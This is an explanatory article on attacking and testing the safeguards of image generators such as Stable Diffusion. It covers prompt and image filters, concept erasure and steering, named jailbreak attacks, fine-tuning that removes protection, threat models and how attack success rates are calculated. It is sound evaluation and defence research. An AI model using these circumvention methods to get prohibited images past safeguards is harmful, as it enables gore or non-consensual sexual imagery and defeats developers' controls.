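# White-box and black-box attacks on image-generator safeguards, and how defences are tested against them

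## How image generators work and where their safeguards sit

An image generator is a machine-learning model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the generators inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Developers forbid certain pictures, such as gore or sexual images of real people. A safeguard is any part of the system built to prevent them, whether a filter outside the model or a change to the model itself.

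Researchers test safeguards by attacking them. In a white-box attack, the tester uses the target's internals, which include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in an input would alter the output). In a black-box attack, the tester doesn't use these internals and relies on the target's outputs or on another model. Both kinds of attack target particular steps in the process that turns the user's words into a picture, and most of the research is written for readers who already know this process.

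### From a prompt to a picture

Diffusion models produce images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, from a small amount to enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to estimate the noise that was added. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains.

Early diffusion models denoised pixels directly, which took a great deal of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the most powerful ones often took hundreds of GPU days, and that producing 50,000 samples took about five days on a single high-end chip. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people barely perceive. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained one network, the encoder, to compress an image into a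 much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a second network, the decoder, to turn a latent back into pixels. The denoising then happens only on latents. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

When a user asks for a red bicycle against a brick wall, a text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion typically uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The later steps of image generation use these vectors instead of the words.

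The denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, starts with a latent of pure random noise and predicts the noise in it over a series of steps. The text vectors enter through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, one matrix turns every location in the latent into a "query", and two others turn every text vector into a "key" and a "value". The better a query matches a key, the more of that key's value is added to the location. This is how the word "red" can affect the colour of the bicycle, though it doesn't always work. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass.

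The training objective for the denoiser fits on one line:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|_2^2$$

Here *x* is a training image, *c* is the set of text vectors for its caption, and *ε* is noise drawn from a normal distribution. The time step *t* is chosen at random and sets how much noise to add. The encoder compresses *x* into a latent, and *z<sub>t</sub>* is that latent with the noise mixed in. The denoiser *ε<sub>θ</sub>*, with weights *θ*, predicts the noise. The double bars with the subscript and superscript 2 give the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, and 𝔼 averages it over images, captions, noise draws and time steps.

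A denoiser lowers its loss by reconstructing whatever images are in the training set, whether permitted or prohibited. Developers therefore have to add safeguards by choosing the training data, changing the weights after the initial training, or running other programs around the model.

One more formula matters, because several safeguards reuse it. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the system exaggerates the difference:

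$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

With *α* above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely than it would with the raw model. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is in effect a direction towards whatever the prompt describes, and a developer who wants less of something can reverse that direction.

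### The safeguards along the path

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it changes | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Images and captions, before training | What the model has a chance to learn | Nobody can switch it off; a holder of the weights can train the missing material in |
| Prompt filter | The user's text, or the vectors made from it | Nothing in the model; it stops the request | Whoever runs the code |
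| Prompt rewriting | The user's text | The text that reaches the generator | Whoever runs the code |
| Concept erasure | Nothing at the time of the request | The weights of the denoiser or the text encoder | A holder of the weights, by further training |
| Steering during generation | The denoiser's predictions at each step | The direction of each step | Whoever runs the code |
| Image filter | The finished picture | Nothing in the model; it withholds the picture | Whoever runs the code |

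The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. The usual example is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers retrained on data cleaned by safety filters (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *PATRONUS*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar use of classifiers on training data to "help prevent or reduce" harmful content.

Prompt filters vary widely in how many harmful prompts they catch and how many harmless ones they block. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues tested a dozen filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful ones, including some that attackers had written to evade filters. A list of forbidden words caught 16% of the harmful prompts and took about a millisecond per prompt. A small fine-tuned language classifier caught 83% but also blocked 15% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4o, used as a filter without worked examples, caught 91% but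 blocked 55% of the harmless prompts, which would make a product nearly unusable. Some filters examine the text vectors that the denoiser will receive instead of the user's wording. GuardT2I, for instance, uses a language model to translate these vectors back into ordinary language.

A language model can also rewrite a request instead of refusing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists one such system, ORES, alongside methods that steer the denoiser during generation. The standard example of steering is SLD, which adds a term to the guidance formula to push each step away from unsafe content. SLD does not change the model's weights, so deleting the extra term restores the original model.

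Unlike the safeguards upstream, an image filter checks the picture itself, so the wording of the prompt doesn't affect it. But the filter sits outside the model, and Li and colleagues note that a user who has the code can disable the line that calls it. They tried to prevent this by moving the check inside the decoder, which they trained to return blank images for the latents of unsafe ones, and then hardened the decoder and the denoiser against retraining. In their tests, the protection survived 500 iterations of fine-tuning on unsafe images, far more than ordinary erasure withstands, though an attacker could run more.

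### Erasing a concept: ESD and UCE

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, such as nudity or one painter's style. Researchers often use two quite different methods from Gandikota and colleagues as baselines.

ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion, 2023) fine-tunes the model away from the concept. *CRCE* (2025) describes the set-up as a frozen copy of the original model guiding a second copy, which is the one that changes. For a noisy latent, the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with a prompt that names the concept and once with none. The difference is the arrow from the guidance formula. ESD reverses it to build a target, and trains the second copy to output that target whenever the prompt names the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss out in full. In the notation used above, it takes two lines, the first for the target and the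 second for the distance from it:

$$g=\epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|g-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right\|_2^2$$

The target is *g*, the frozen copy is *ε*<sub>0</sub>, and the copy in training is *ε<sub>θ</sub>*. The symbol *c* now stands for the concept to erase, and *η* sets how strongly training pushes the model away from it. The method needs only the concept's name, not pictures of it. SLD does its steering arithmetic at every step of every request, while ESD trains the result into the weights once, so ESD is in effect a permanent form of steering.

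ESD has two variants. ESD-x alters only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and suits concepts that users name in the prompt, such as an artist's style. ESD-u alters the other layers and suits concepts like nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention them. Testers need to know which variant they are testing, because ESD-x leaves most of the denoiser unchanged.

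UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2024) involves no training loop. It edits the matrices that produce the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. In the general form that Kim and Qi give for edits of this type, the new matrix is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\left\|M_{\text{new}}\,a-M_{\text{old}}\,b\right\|_2^2$$

*M*<sub>old</sub> is the original matrix and *M*<sub>new</sub> its replacement. If *a* is the text vector for "Van Gogh" and *b* the vector for "artist", the new matrix should give the same output for *a* as the old matrix gave for *b*. The expression is a sum of squares, so ordinary linear algebra gives the minimum directly. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), each erasure took 200 training iterations with ESD and a single update with UCE. The formula alone constrains the new matrix's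 output only for *a*, so UCE adds terms that keep the output the same for concepts the developer wants to preserve. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) singles out this feature in describing UCE.

ESD and UCE both identify the concept to be erased by its name. *CRCE* argues that ESD considers only the specified concept and ignores related and unrelated ones, so its loss neither covers synonyms nor protects neighbouring concepts. UCE protects neighbouring concepts only if someone lists them. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that methods of this family depend on prompts their developers chose in advance, and so offer no guarantee for other prompts. To address this, some later methods include attacks in the erasure process.

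When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ESD-protected model on unsafe images, the protection failed after about two iterations. Kim and Qi's claim that ESD works by "ensuring erased concepts remain irrecoverable" is therefore too strong. Erasure of this sort changes how the model responds to a prompt, but on this evidence most of the underlying ability stays in the weights.

### A model at home and a model behind a service

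Every safeguard in the table is optional for someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer. They can delete the code for the filters, rewriting and steering, and undo erasure with a short period of training. Users of a hosted service can't do this because the weights and filters stay on the company's machines. They send a request and get back a picture or a refusal. Outsiders know about the layers in between largely from the companies' own documents.

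OpenAI discloses the most about its safeguards. ChatGPT Images 2.0 runs on the model GPT-Image-2, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes its checks. Classifiers screen the request before it reaches the generator. A second model, trained to reason about content policy, then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and examines the generated image before the user sees it.

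OpenAI also measured the layers separately. It wrote prompts to provoke violations, generated the images, and had an automated grader judge each one by the consensus of ten verdicts. For each violating image, OpenAI then worked out which checks would have caught it. The product has an instant mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
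|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one of the two | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two modes are nearly as safe as each other overall. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into a harmless one, so it produces far fewer bad images, but the checks miss a larger share of them, presumably because those that remain are subtler. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on the generator it is paired with, and a tester cannot assume the same rate for another system.

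How much each layer contributes also depends on the subject of the prompt. In the tests in OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, the larger of two new models answered 90.4% of political prompts with a safe image. It did so for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the blocking layers stopped another 89.1%. Overall, unsafe images got through for 1.09% of prompts with that model and 1.64% with Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 in its own card, a few months earlier, was 0.9%. All these tests used prompts fixed in advance, so they do not measure how well the safeguards resist an attacker who adjusts after each refusal.

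Google publishes much less. Nano Banana 2 is the popular name of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, as the title of Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* shows. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists dataset filtering, several stages of safety-related training and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", but gives no catch rate for any of them. An outside tester who gets a refusal from Nano Banana 2 can hardly tell which layer produced it.

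### Newer generators and older test models

Some hosted systems no longer use diffusion. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into the language model, which produces an image autoregressively, or piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. OpenAI (2025) contrasted this with its earlier diffusion model, DALL·E, and warned that the change brought new risks. The company scheduled DALL·E 2 and 3 for retirement on May 12, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also belongs to a family of multimodal models that take in text and pictures and can return both.

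Many newer open models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image, whereas older models predict the noise itself. ESD's loss does not fit these newer models without changes. *FlowErase-OPD* (August 2026) describes one baseline that rewrites the loss for velocities and another, DVE, that needs no training because it treats a concept as a direction within the velocity field.

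Most published attacks and defences still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022, because the weights are public, the models run on a single graphics card, and new results are easy to compare with earlier ones. Testers can also compute gradients through every part of these models, from the text encoder to the decoder. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do this for GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana 2.

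## Deciding what the attacker can see and do

A safeguard that stops someone typing into a web page may fail against someone who has downloaded the model. Testers therefore start with a threat model, which is a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper about language models, adds computational effort. For an image generator, testers need to decide what the attacker wants, what they can read, what they can submit or alter, and how much computation they can use.

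### The four choices

A single formula can show all four. Kim and Qi describe an attack on a concept-erased model as a search for inputs that bring the erased subject back. In simplified form:

$$\min_{z,\,y}\ \left\|G(z,y)-x^{*}\right\|$$

Here *G* is the safeguarded generator, *y* is the prompt, *z* is the starting noise and *x\** is a picture of the erased subject. The bars denote the distance between the generated picture and *x\**.

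The attacker's goal here is what NIST calls "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system. An attacker might instead want to slow the service down or steal private data, but those goals need other tests. Testers still have to decide how specific the goal is, because some attackers would settle for any sexual image, while others want the exact scene that the system refused. Jin and colleagues use the stricter definition of a successful jailbreak, which requires the picture to be harmful and to match the original request.

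An attacker's search method depends on what they can see. Someone with the weights can use gradients to bring the picture closer to *x\**. Some machine-learning services return a confidence score with each answer, which is a rougher guide. A hosted image generator usually returns only a picture or a refusal, but an attacker can score the pictures with their own classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar attacks on language models, in which one model generates prompts and another scores the target's answers.

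The variables an attacker controls depend on what they can submit. A visitor to a website controls only *y*, and can enter it only as words. Someone running the model at home can also set *z*, or give the denoiser a learned embedding, which is a vector fitted to example images and used in place of a word. They can also alter *G* by changing the weights or the code. NIST calls the power to change the weights "model control" and lists two ways to get it: openly available weights and services that let customers fine-tune a model.

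The budget limits how many times the attacker can run *G* and how much computing they can do between runs. For attacks on image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That number may not apply to image generators, where each query takes longer and costs more. A test that stops after 100 queries doesn't cover attackers who would make more, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations can miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck would find.

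### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

NIST defines attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Taken literally, this means that anyone who downloads an open model is a grey-box attacker if the developer kept the training data private. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a more practical definition, in which a white-box attacker may not know the distribution of the training data, because the details of the finished model matter more for building an attack.

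The term "black-box" covers two kinds of attacker, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) distinguished early on. One sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs. The other trains a local model, attacks it with white-box methods, and then tries the results on the target. The survey called the first kind "adaptive", but researchers now use that word for an attacker who designs the attack around a particular defence.

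Later papers defined these categories differently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes query-based attacks as grey-box and reserves "black-box" for attacks prepared on another model, on the grounds that these gain no direct knowledge of the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* lists a further "no-box" category for attackers with neither knowledge nor direct access. *Random Spiking* noted in 2018 that some researchers used "black-box" to mean only that the attack did not target the defence.

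The four choices give more stable definitions:

- A white-box attacker reads the internals of the target, including those of its safeguards.
- A grey-box attacker reads some of the target's parts, such as a public text encoder inside an otherwise secret system.
- A query-based black-box attacker reads only what the system returns. The number of calls is the main limit on the budget.
- A surrogate-based black-box attacker spends most of the budget on a surrogate, a different model that they can read. They may call the target only once, to submit the finished prompt.

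The last two can overlap, because an attacker can use the target's responses to train the surrogate. None of the four terms specifies the attacker's goal or what the attacker can submit, so a tester has to state those separately.

### Why more access should never hurt the attacker

An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. They can ignore the weights, type prompts and look at the pictures. So the best attack available to them must succeed at least as often as the best attack available to an outsider with the same goal and budget. In symbols, let *s*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* on a fixed system, and let *W* and *B* be the sets of attacks open to the white-box and black-box attackers. Then:

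$$B\subseteq W\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{a\in W}s(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in B}s(a)$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) relies on this when it states that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, "but not the other way around". If the best possible white-box attack works on 5% of requests, no black-box attack can do better, but if the best black-box attack works on 5%, a white-box attack might still work on 90%. White-box tests are attractive because, in principle, they set an upper limit on the success rate of black-box attacks, including those nobody has invented yet.

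In practice the ceiling depends on two conditions. The first is that the white-box attack searches well. The inequality compares the best attacks in each set, but a test measures only the attacks that someone ran. Some defences make gradients useless without removing the underlying weakness, so a gradient-based attack can fail where an outsider's trial and error succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack built for this situation that got past several such defences. A simple precaution is to run the outsider's attacks as part of the white-box test and count the best result. AutoAttack applies the same idea. *Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on concept erasure, describes it as running several attacks separately and keeping the best output.

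The second condition is that both attackers face the same complete system. Jin and colleagues define that system as a prompt filter, a diffusion model and an image filter. Their results show what can happen when an attack accounts for only part of it. They ran five attacks on seven generators, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and a separate classifier as the image filter. The table gives the range of results across the seven generators for three of these attacks, where a result counts the prompts that passed both filters and produced a harmful image.

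| Attack | Label in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | White-box | 0.5–0.75% |

SneakyPrompt beat both "white-box" attacks on every generator. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because a true white-box attacker on this system would know about the GPT-4o-mini filter and look for prompts that pass it. Ring-A-Bell prepares its prompts with a text encoder, without accounting for the filters. Jin and colleagues attribute its low score to random-looking tokens in the prompts, which a language model detects easily.

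Some researchers object to the white-box standard. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that in security-sensitive settings, complete knowledge of a model and its defence would have to come from a well-placed insider, so a fair test would include the organisation's protections against insiders. The review adds that a defence can use randomness that even an insider cannot predict. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues instead that it is unreasonable to assume a defence's algorithm will stay secret, and that anyone who relies on a secret should show that queries cannot reveal it.

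The objection has no force for open models, because anyone can download the weights. It has some force for hosted models, but secrecy gives only partial protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers recovered the hidden dimensions and one layer of commercial language models using only queries, and that attacks prepared on open models can work on closed ones. Randomness doesn't invalidate the inequality, because both attackers face it. A white-box result for a hosted service is therefore best read as a worst case, not as a forecast of what ordinary outsiders will achieve.

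### One attack, two labels

The usual labels, "white-box" and "black-box", don't fully describe the access an attack needs. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) describe their Ring-A-Bell attack as needing only black-box access to the target, but it prepares its prompts offline with a general-purpose text encoder, such as CLIP's. They tried these prompts on four online services, including Midjourney and DALL·E 2. They contrasted Ring-A-Bell with P4D (Prompting4Debugging), which needs internal access to both the safeguarded model and an unprotected one because it compares their noise predictions.

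Several papers on erasure and defence also call Ring-A-Bell black-box, including those by Meng and colleagues and by Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (*DiSCO*, 2026). *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a rare black-box method" because it needs no model parameters. Jin and colleagues, however, list it among the white-box attacks in their experiments and call it "model-agnostic" elsewhere in the same paper.

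Researchers also disagree about how to classify MMA-Diffusion. Jin et al. and Zhang et al. call it white-box, while Kim and Qi place it among the attacks that don't need access to the diffusion model, since it works on a surrogate. Describing the attacks by what they read and submit removes most of the disagreement.

| Attack | Labels in the literature | What it reads | What it submits |
|---|---|---|---|
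| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box, white-box | A general text encoder | Text |
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box, "without LDM access" | A surrogate built on CLIP | Text; also altered pictures for editing services |
| P4D | White-box | The safeguarded denoiser and an unprotected one | Text |
| Circumventing Concept Erasure | White-box | The safeguarded denoiser | A learned embedding |

All the labels depend on what the attacker reads, but they apply to different parts of the system. Hsu, Meng, Kim and their co-authors base the label on whether the attacker reads the diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues base it on whether the attacker uses gradients and internal representations, apparently even those of a surrogate. Jin and colleagues don't spell out their rule, but they say white-box methods "require model access" to write their prompts, which would cover Ring-A-Bell if a text encoder counts as a model.

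The right label also depends on the target. If the target is a version of Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP's text encoder, an attacker who prepares prompts with that encoder has access to part of the target, so the attack is grey-box. If the attacker enters the same prompts into a service whose encoder is unknown, CLIP is only a surrogate. The public encoder is also only a surrogate if a developer has retrained the target's text encoder to erase a concept.

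None of the labels describes what the attacker submits, which matters more to a company that runs a website. P4D and Circumventing Concept Erasure are both "white-box", but P4D produces text that anyone can paste into a prompt box, while Circumventing Concept Erasure produces a vector, which a text-only service cannot accept. Zhang and colleagues ran the 451 prompts released by P4D's developers on newer models without optimising them for each one, which turned a white-box attack into a surrogate-based one. A nudity detector flagged 8.9% of the resulting images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 18.8% of those from Flux.

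### A black-box defence

"White-box" and "black-box" also describe the access a defence needs. ESD is a white-box defence because a developer can apply it only by changing the generator's weights. A company that builds an app on someone else's hosted generator can't do that. DiSCO is for operators in this position. Zhang and colleagues call it "strictly black-box" because it only has to send prompts to the generator and examine the pictures, without access to weights, gradients or activations.

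DiSCO starts when an image classifier flags a picture as unsafe. A language model then suggests words to add to the end of the user's prompt. DiSCO generates a quick draft image for each suggestion and compares it with two small sets of pictures from the same generator, 25 that people labelled safe and 25 that they labelled unsafe. The score rises with similarity to the safe set and falls with similarity to the unsafe one. DiSCO keeps the four best prompts, extends each of them in four ways, and repeats this until it has added 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first step needs 4 drafts and each of the other 11 needs 16:

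$$4+11\times 4\times 4=180$$

Each flagged prompt therefore requires 180 draft images and a final one. The drafts take less computation than full images because they use only four denoising steps each. Still, a defender without access to the model's gradients has to make up for them with extra queries, just as a black-box attacker does.

Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on four unprotected models and four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from four published attacks. With DiSCO, the share of prompts that produced detectable nudity fell from 32.9% to 18.8% on average. It fell by more than half on the ESD-protected model, from 11.7% to 4.8%, but by less than a third on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 67.1% to 46.2%.

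These figures need some care because the same detector, NudeNet, both triggers DiSCO and measures its success, so any nudity that NudeNet misses counts as safe at both stages. An operator who withheld every picture that NudeNet flagged would score 0% on this measure. DiSCO's advantage over a plain image filter is that many users get a harmless picture instead of a refusal, and an operator could still run the filter on DiSCO's output. The attack prompts came from lists that others had already released, so the main results describe an attacker who doesn't know that DiSCO is there.

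Readers can't tell from the label "black-box" which attackers DiSCO can stop. It sits in front of the generator, so anyone who runs the whole system on their own computer can delete it.

### Which attackers matter for which deployment

Anyone who releases a model's weights has to expect every kind of attacker, so a test with text prompts alone can be badly misleading. When Chen and colleagues tested 13 safeguards with Ring-A-Bell's text prompts, the strongest setting of SLD, which steers the denoiser during generation, did best, cutting the number of unsafe images by 96% compared with the original model. A version of the model with an adversarially trained text encoder came second, with a 94% cut. But Chen and colleagues warn that safeguards like SLD may be unsuitable for open-source release, because users can delete the steering from the code.

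A hosted service that accepts only text faces query-based and surrogate-based attackers. The developer, who has the weights, can also run a white-box test in-house. To give a useful upper bound on what those attackers can achieve, the test should cover the whole system, including its filters, and produce prompts that a user could type. An attack with learned embeddings can show that a concept is still in the weights, but it overstates what the service's users can do.

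Editing services also accept pictures, which gives an attacker a second input to manipulate. Unlike text tokens, pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can change them by tiny amounts and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, apply gradient methods to them directly. The attacker can therefore use a surrogate model to adjust a picture, then upload it with a prompt. Testing a service with text alone does not cover this attack.

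Fine-tuning services are the hardest to place on the usual scale from black-box to white-box. The customer never sees the weights but can change them by supplying training examples. Such an attacker has only black-box knowledge but is among the most powerful. Vassilev and colleagues describe "fine-tuning circumvention" attacks that remove refusals and other safeguards inside a model. An ESD-protected image generator lost its protection after about two iterations of fine-tuning, which suggests that these attacks might need little training unless the company screens the examples or tests the model again afterwards.

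| Deployment | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can submit or alter | Attackers to test against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything | Text, pictures, embeddings and starting noise; the weights and the code | White-box attackers using every kind of input; attackers who retrain the model or delete its filters |
| Hosted service, text only | A picture or a refusal | Text | Query-based and surrogate-based attackers; in-house, a white-box attacker limited to text, as a worst case |
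| Hosted editing service | A picture or a refusal | Text and pictures | The same attackers, using text and pictures separately and together |
| Fine-tuning service | A picture or a refusal from the retrained model | Text and training examples, which change the weights | The attackers for a text-only service, before and after fine-tuning; customers who use training examples to undo a safeguard |

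## Defining and calculating attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image despite every safeguard under test. Researchers calculate it in many ways, depending on what they count as a success and what they divide the successes by. A single experiment can give 52% or 6% depending on what the tester counts.

### Four conditions for a success

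The strict definition of success in JailbreakDiffBench, which Jin and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, has four conditions. An attack starts with a prohibited request, *p*, and turns it into an adversarial prompt, *q*. The generator makes a picture, *x*, from *q*. The attack succeeds only if *q* passes the prompt filter, *x* passes the image filter, a judge finds *x* harmful, and *x* matches the original request. For *n* requests:

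$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_{\text{text}}(q_i)\;F_{\text{image}}(x_i)\;J(x_i)\;M(p_i,x_i)$$

The two *F*s are the filters, *J* is the judge and *M* is the check for a match. Each equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 0 if any condition fails, and leaving out a factor changes what the rate measures.

| Condition left out | What the rate then measures |
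|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Success for someone who has removed the prompt filter |
| Image filter | How often the system makes a prohibited picture, including pictures it withholds |
| Both filters | How often the generator alone makes a prohibited picture, the usual measure in research on concept erasure |
| Judge | How often a picture that matches the request gets out, harmful or not |
| Match | How often any harmful picture gets out, even one unrelated to the request |
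| Judge and match | The bypass rate, or how often the filters let a picture through |

Jin and colleagues leave matching (*M*) out of their success rates and report it separately, so the rates overstate how often an attacker who wants a particular scene would succeed.

A bypass rate also depends on which filters the prompts have to pass. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which compares culture-specific prompts with a control set, reports that on one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.1% of the control prompts passed the prompt filter, 91.4% passed the image filter and 83.6% passed both. The prompt filter blocked 7.9% and the image filter blocked 8.6%, which together nearly equal the 16.4% blocked overall, so the filters caught almost entirely different prompts. These figures don't measure how many of the pictures were harmful.

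### From 207 bypasses to 23 successes

Jin and colleagues ran their attacks on 400 prompts, 50 from each of eight categories such as hate content and illegal activities. They left out copyright because human annotators would have had trouble verifying the results. GPT-4o judged the pictures that got past the GPT-4o-mini prompt filter and the image filter. One of the attacks, PGJ, is a black-box method in which a language model rewrites the request. Against Stable Diffusion 1.5 it produced these results:

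| Outcome | Prompts | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both filters | 207 | 51.75% |
| Also gave a picture that the judge found harmful | 23 | 5.75% |
| Also had that verdict confirmed by people | 22 | 5.50% |

The judge rated 184 of the 207 pictures that got past the filters, or 89%, as harmless. A rewrite that obscures the request enough to pass a filter can presumably also obscure it for the generator, which then produces a harmless image.

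Bypass rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order. On this generator, SneakyPrompt got only 7.00% of its prompts past the filters, and PGJ's bypass rate is more than seven times as high. But all of SneakyPrompt's pictures that got through were harmful, so its success rate is also 7.00%, which is higher than PGJ's.

The published figures don't show how many of PGJ's 23 harmful pictures matched the original request. Its matching score of 37.20% doesn't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 400, so the score must use a different denominator or partial marks. Under the full definition, PGJ's success rate could be between 0% and 5.75%.

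### The margin of error

Another 400 prompts of the same kind would probably not give exactly 23 successes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates near zero, where the simplest textbook formula is unreliable. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

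$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 23 successes in 400, *p̂* is 0.0575 and the formula gives 0.0617 ± 0.0231, or about 3.9% to 8.5%.

SneakyPrompt's 28 successes give an interval of 4.9% to 9.9%. The two ranges overlap too much to show which attack works better. Both attacks started from the same 400 requests, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It would use only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded. To do this, a tester needs each attack's outcome on every request, not just the totals.

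An attack with no observed successes can still have a success rate above zero. Human annotators confirmed no successes for Ring-A-Bell on this generator, but the Wilson interval for 0 in 400 extends to about 1%. Uncertainty is much greater with small test sets, where one success in 50 prompts gives a rate of 2% and an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%.

The interval reflects only the variation due to which prompts were chosen for the test. It doesn't include errors by the judge or differences between repeated runs of the same attack. It is also calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of what attackers ask for. But Jin and colleagues chose equal numbers from each category, so their overall rate gives every category the same weight, however often real users ask for it.

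### Prompts, pictures and repeated attempts

Suppose a tester generates four pictures from each of ten prompts, and four of the 40 pictures are prohibited. The success rate per picture is 10%. If all four came from one prompt, the rate per prompt is also 10%, but if they came from four different prompts, it is 40%.

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates the success rate per prompt. Its measure, ASR-N, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of *N* pictures is unsafe and gets past the safeguards. The strongest attack in the comparison scored 86.56% with four pictures per prompt, averaged over three safety checkers. Its success rate per picture could be as low as 21.64%, if each successful prompt worked once in four tries, or as high as 86.56%, if each worked every time.

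If every picture has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* pictures is:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each picture, its chance of succeeding at least once in four pictures is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. This is the highest rate that a 5% average can give over four pictures, and it assumes that every prompt is equally difficult. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which lowers the rate. For example, if one prompt in 20 always works and the other 19 never do, the success rate is 5% both per picture and over four pictures.

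Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 language-model responses to each prompt under many different settings. The average success rate per response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

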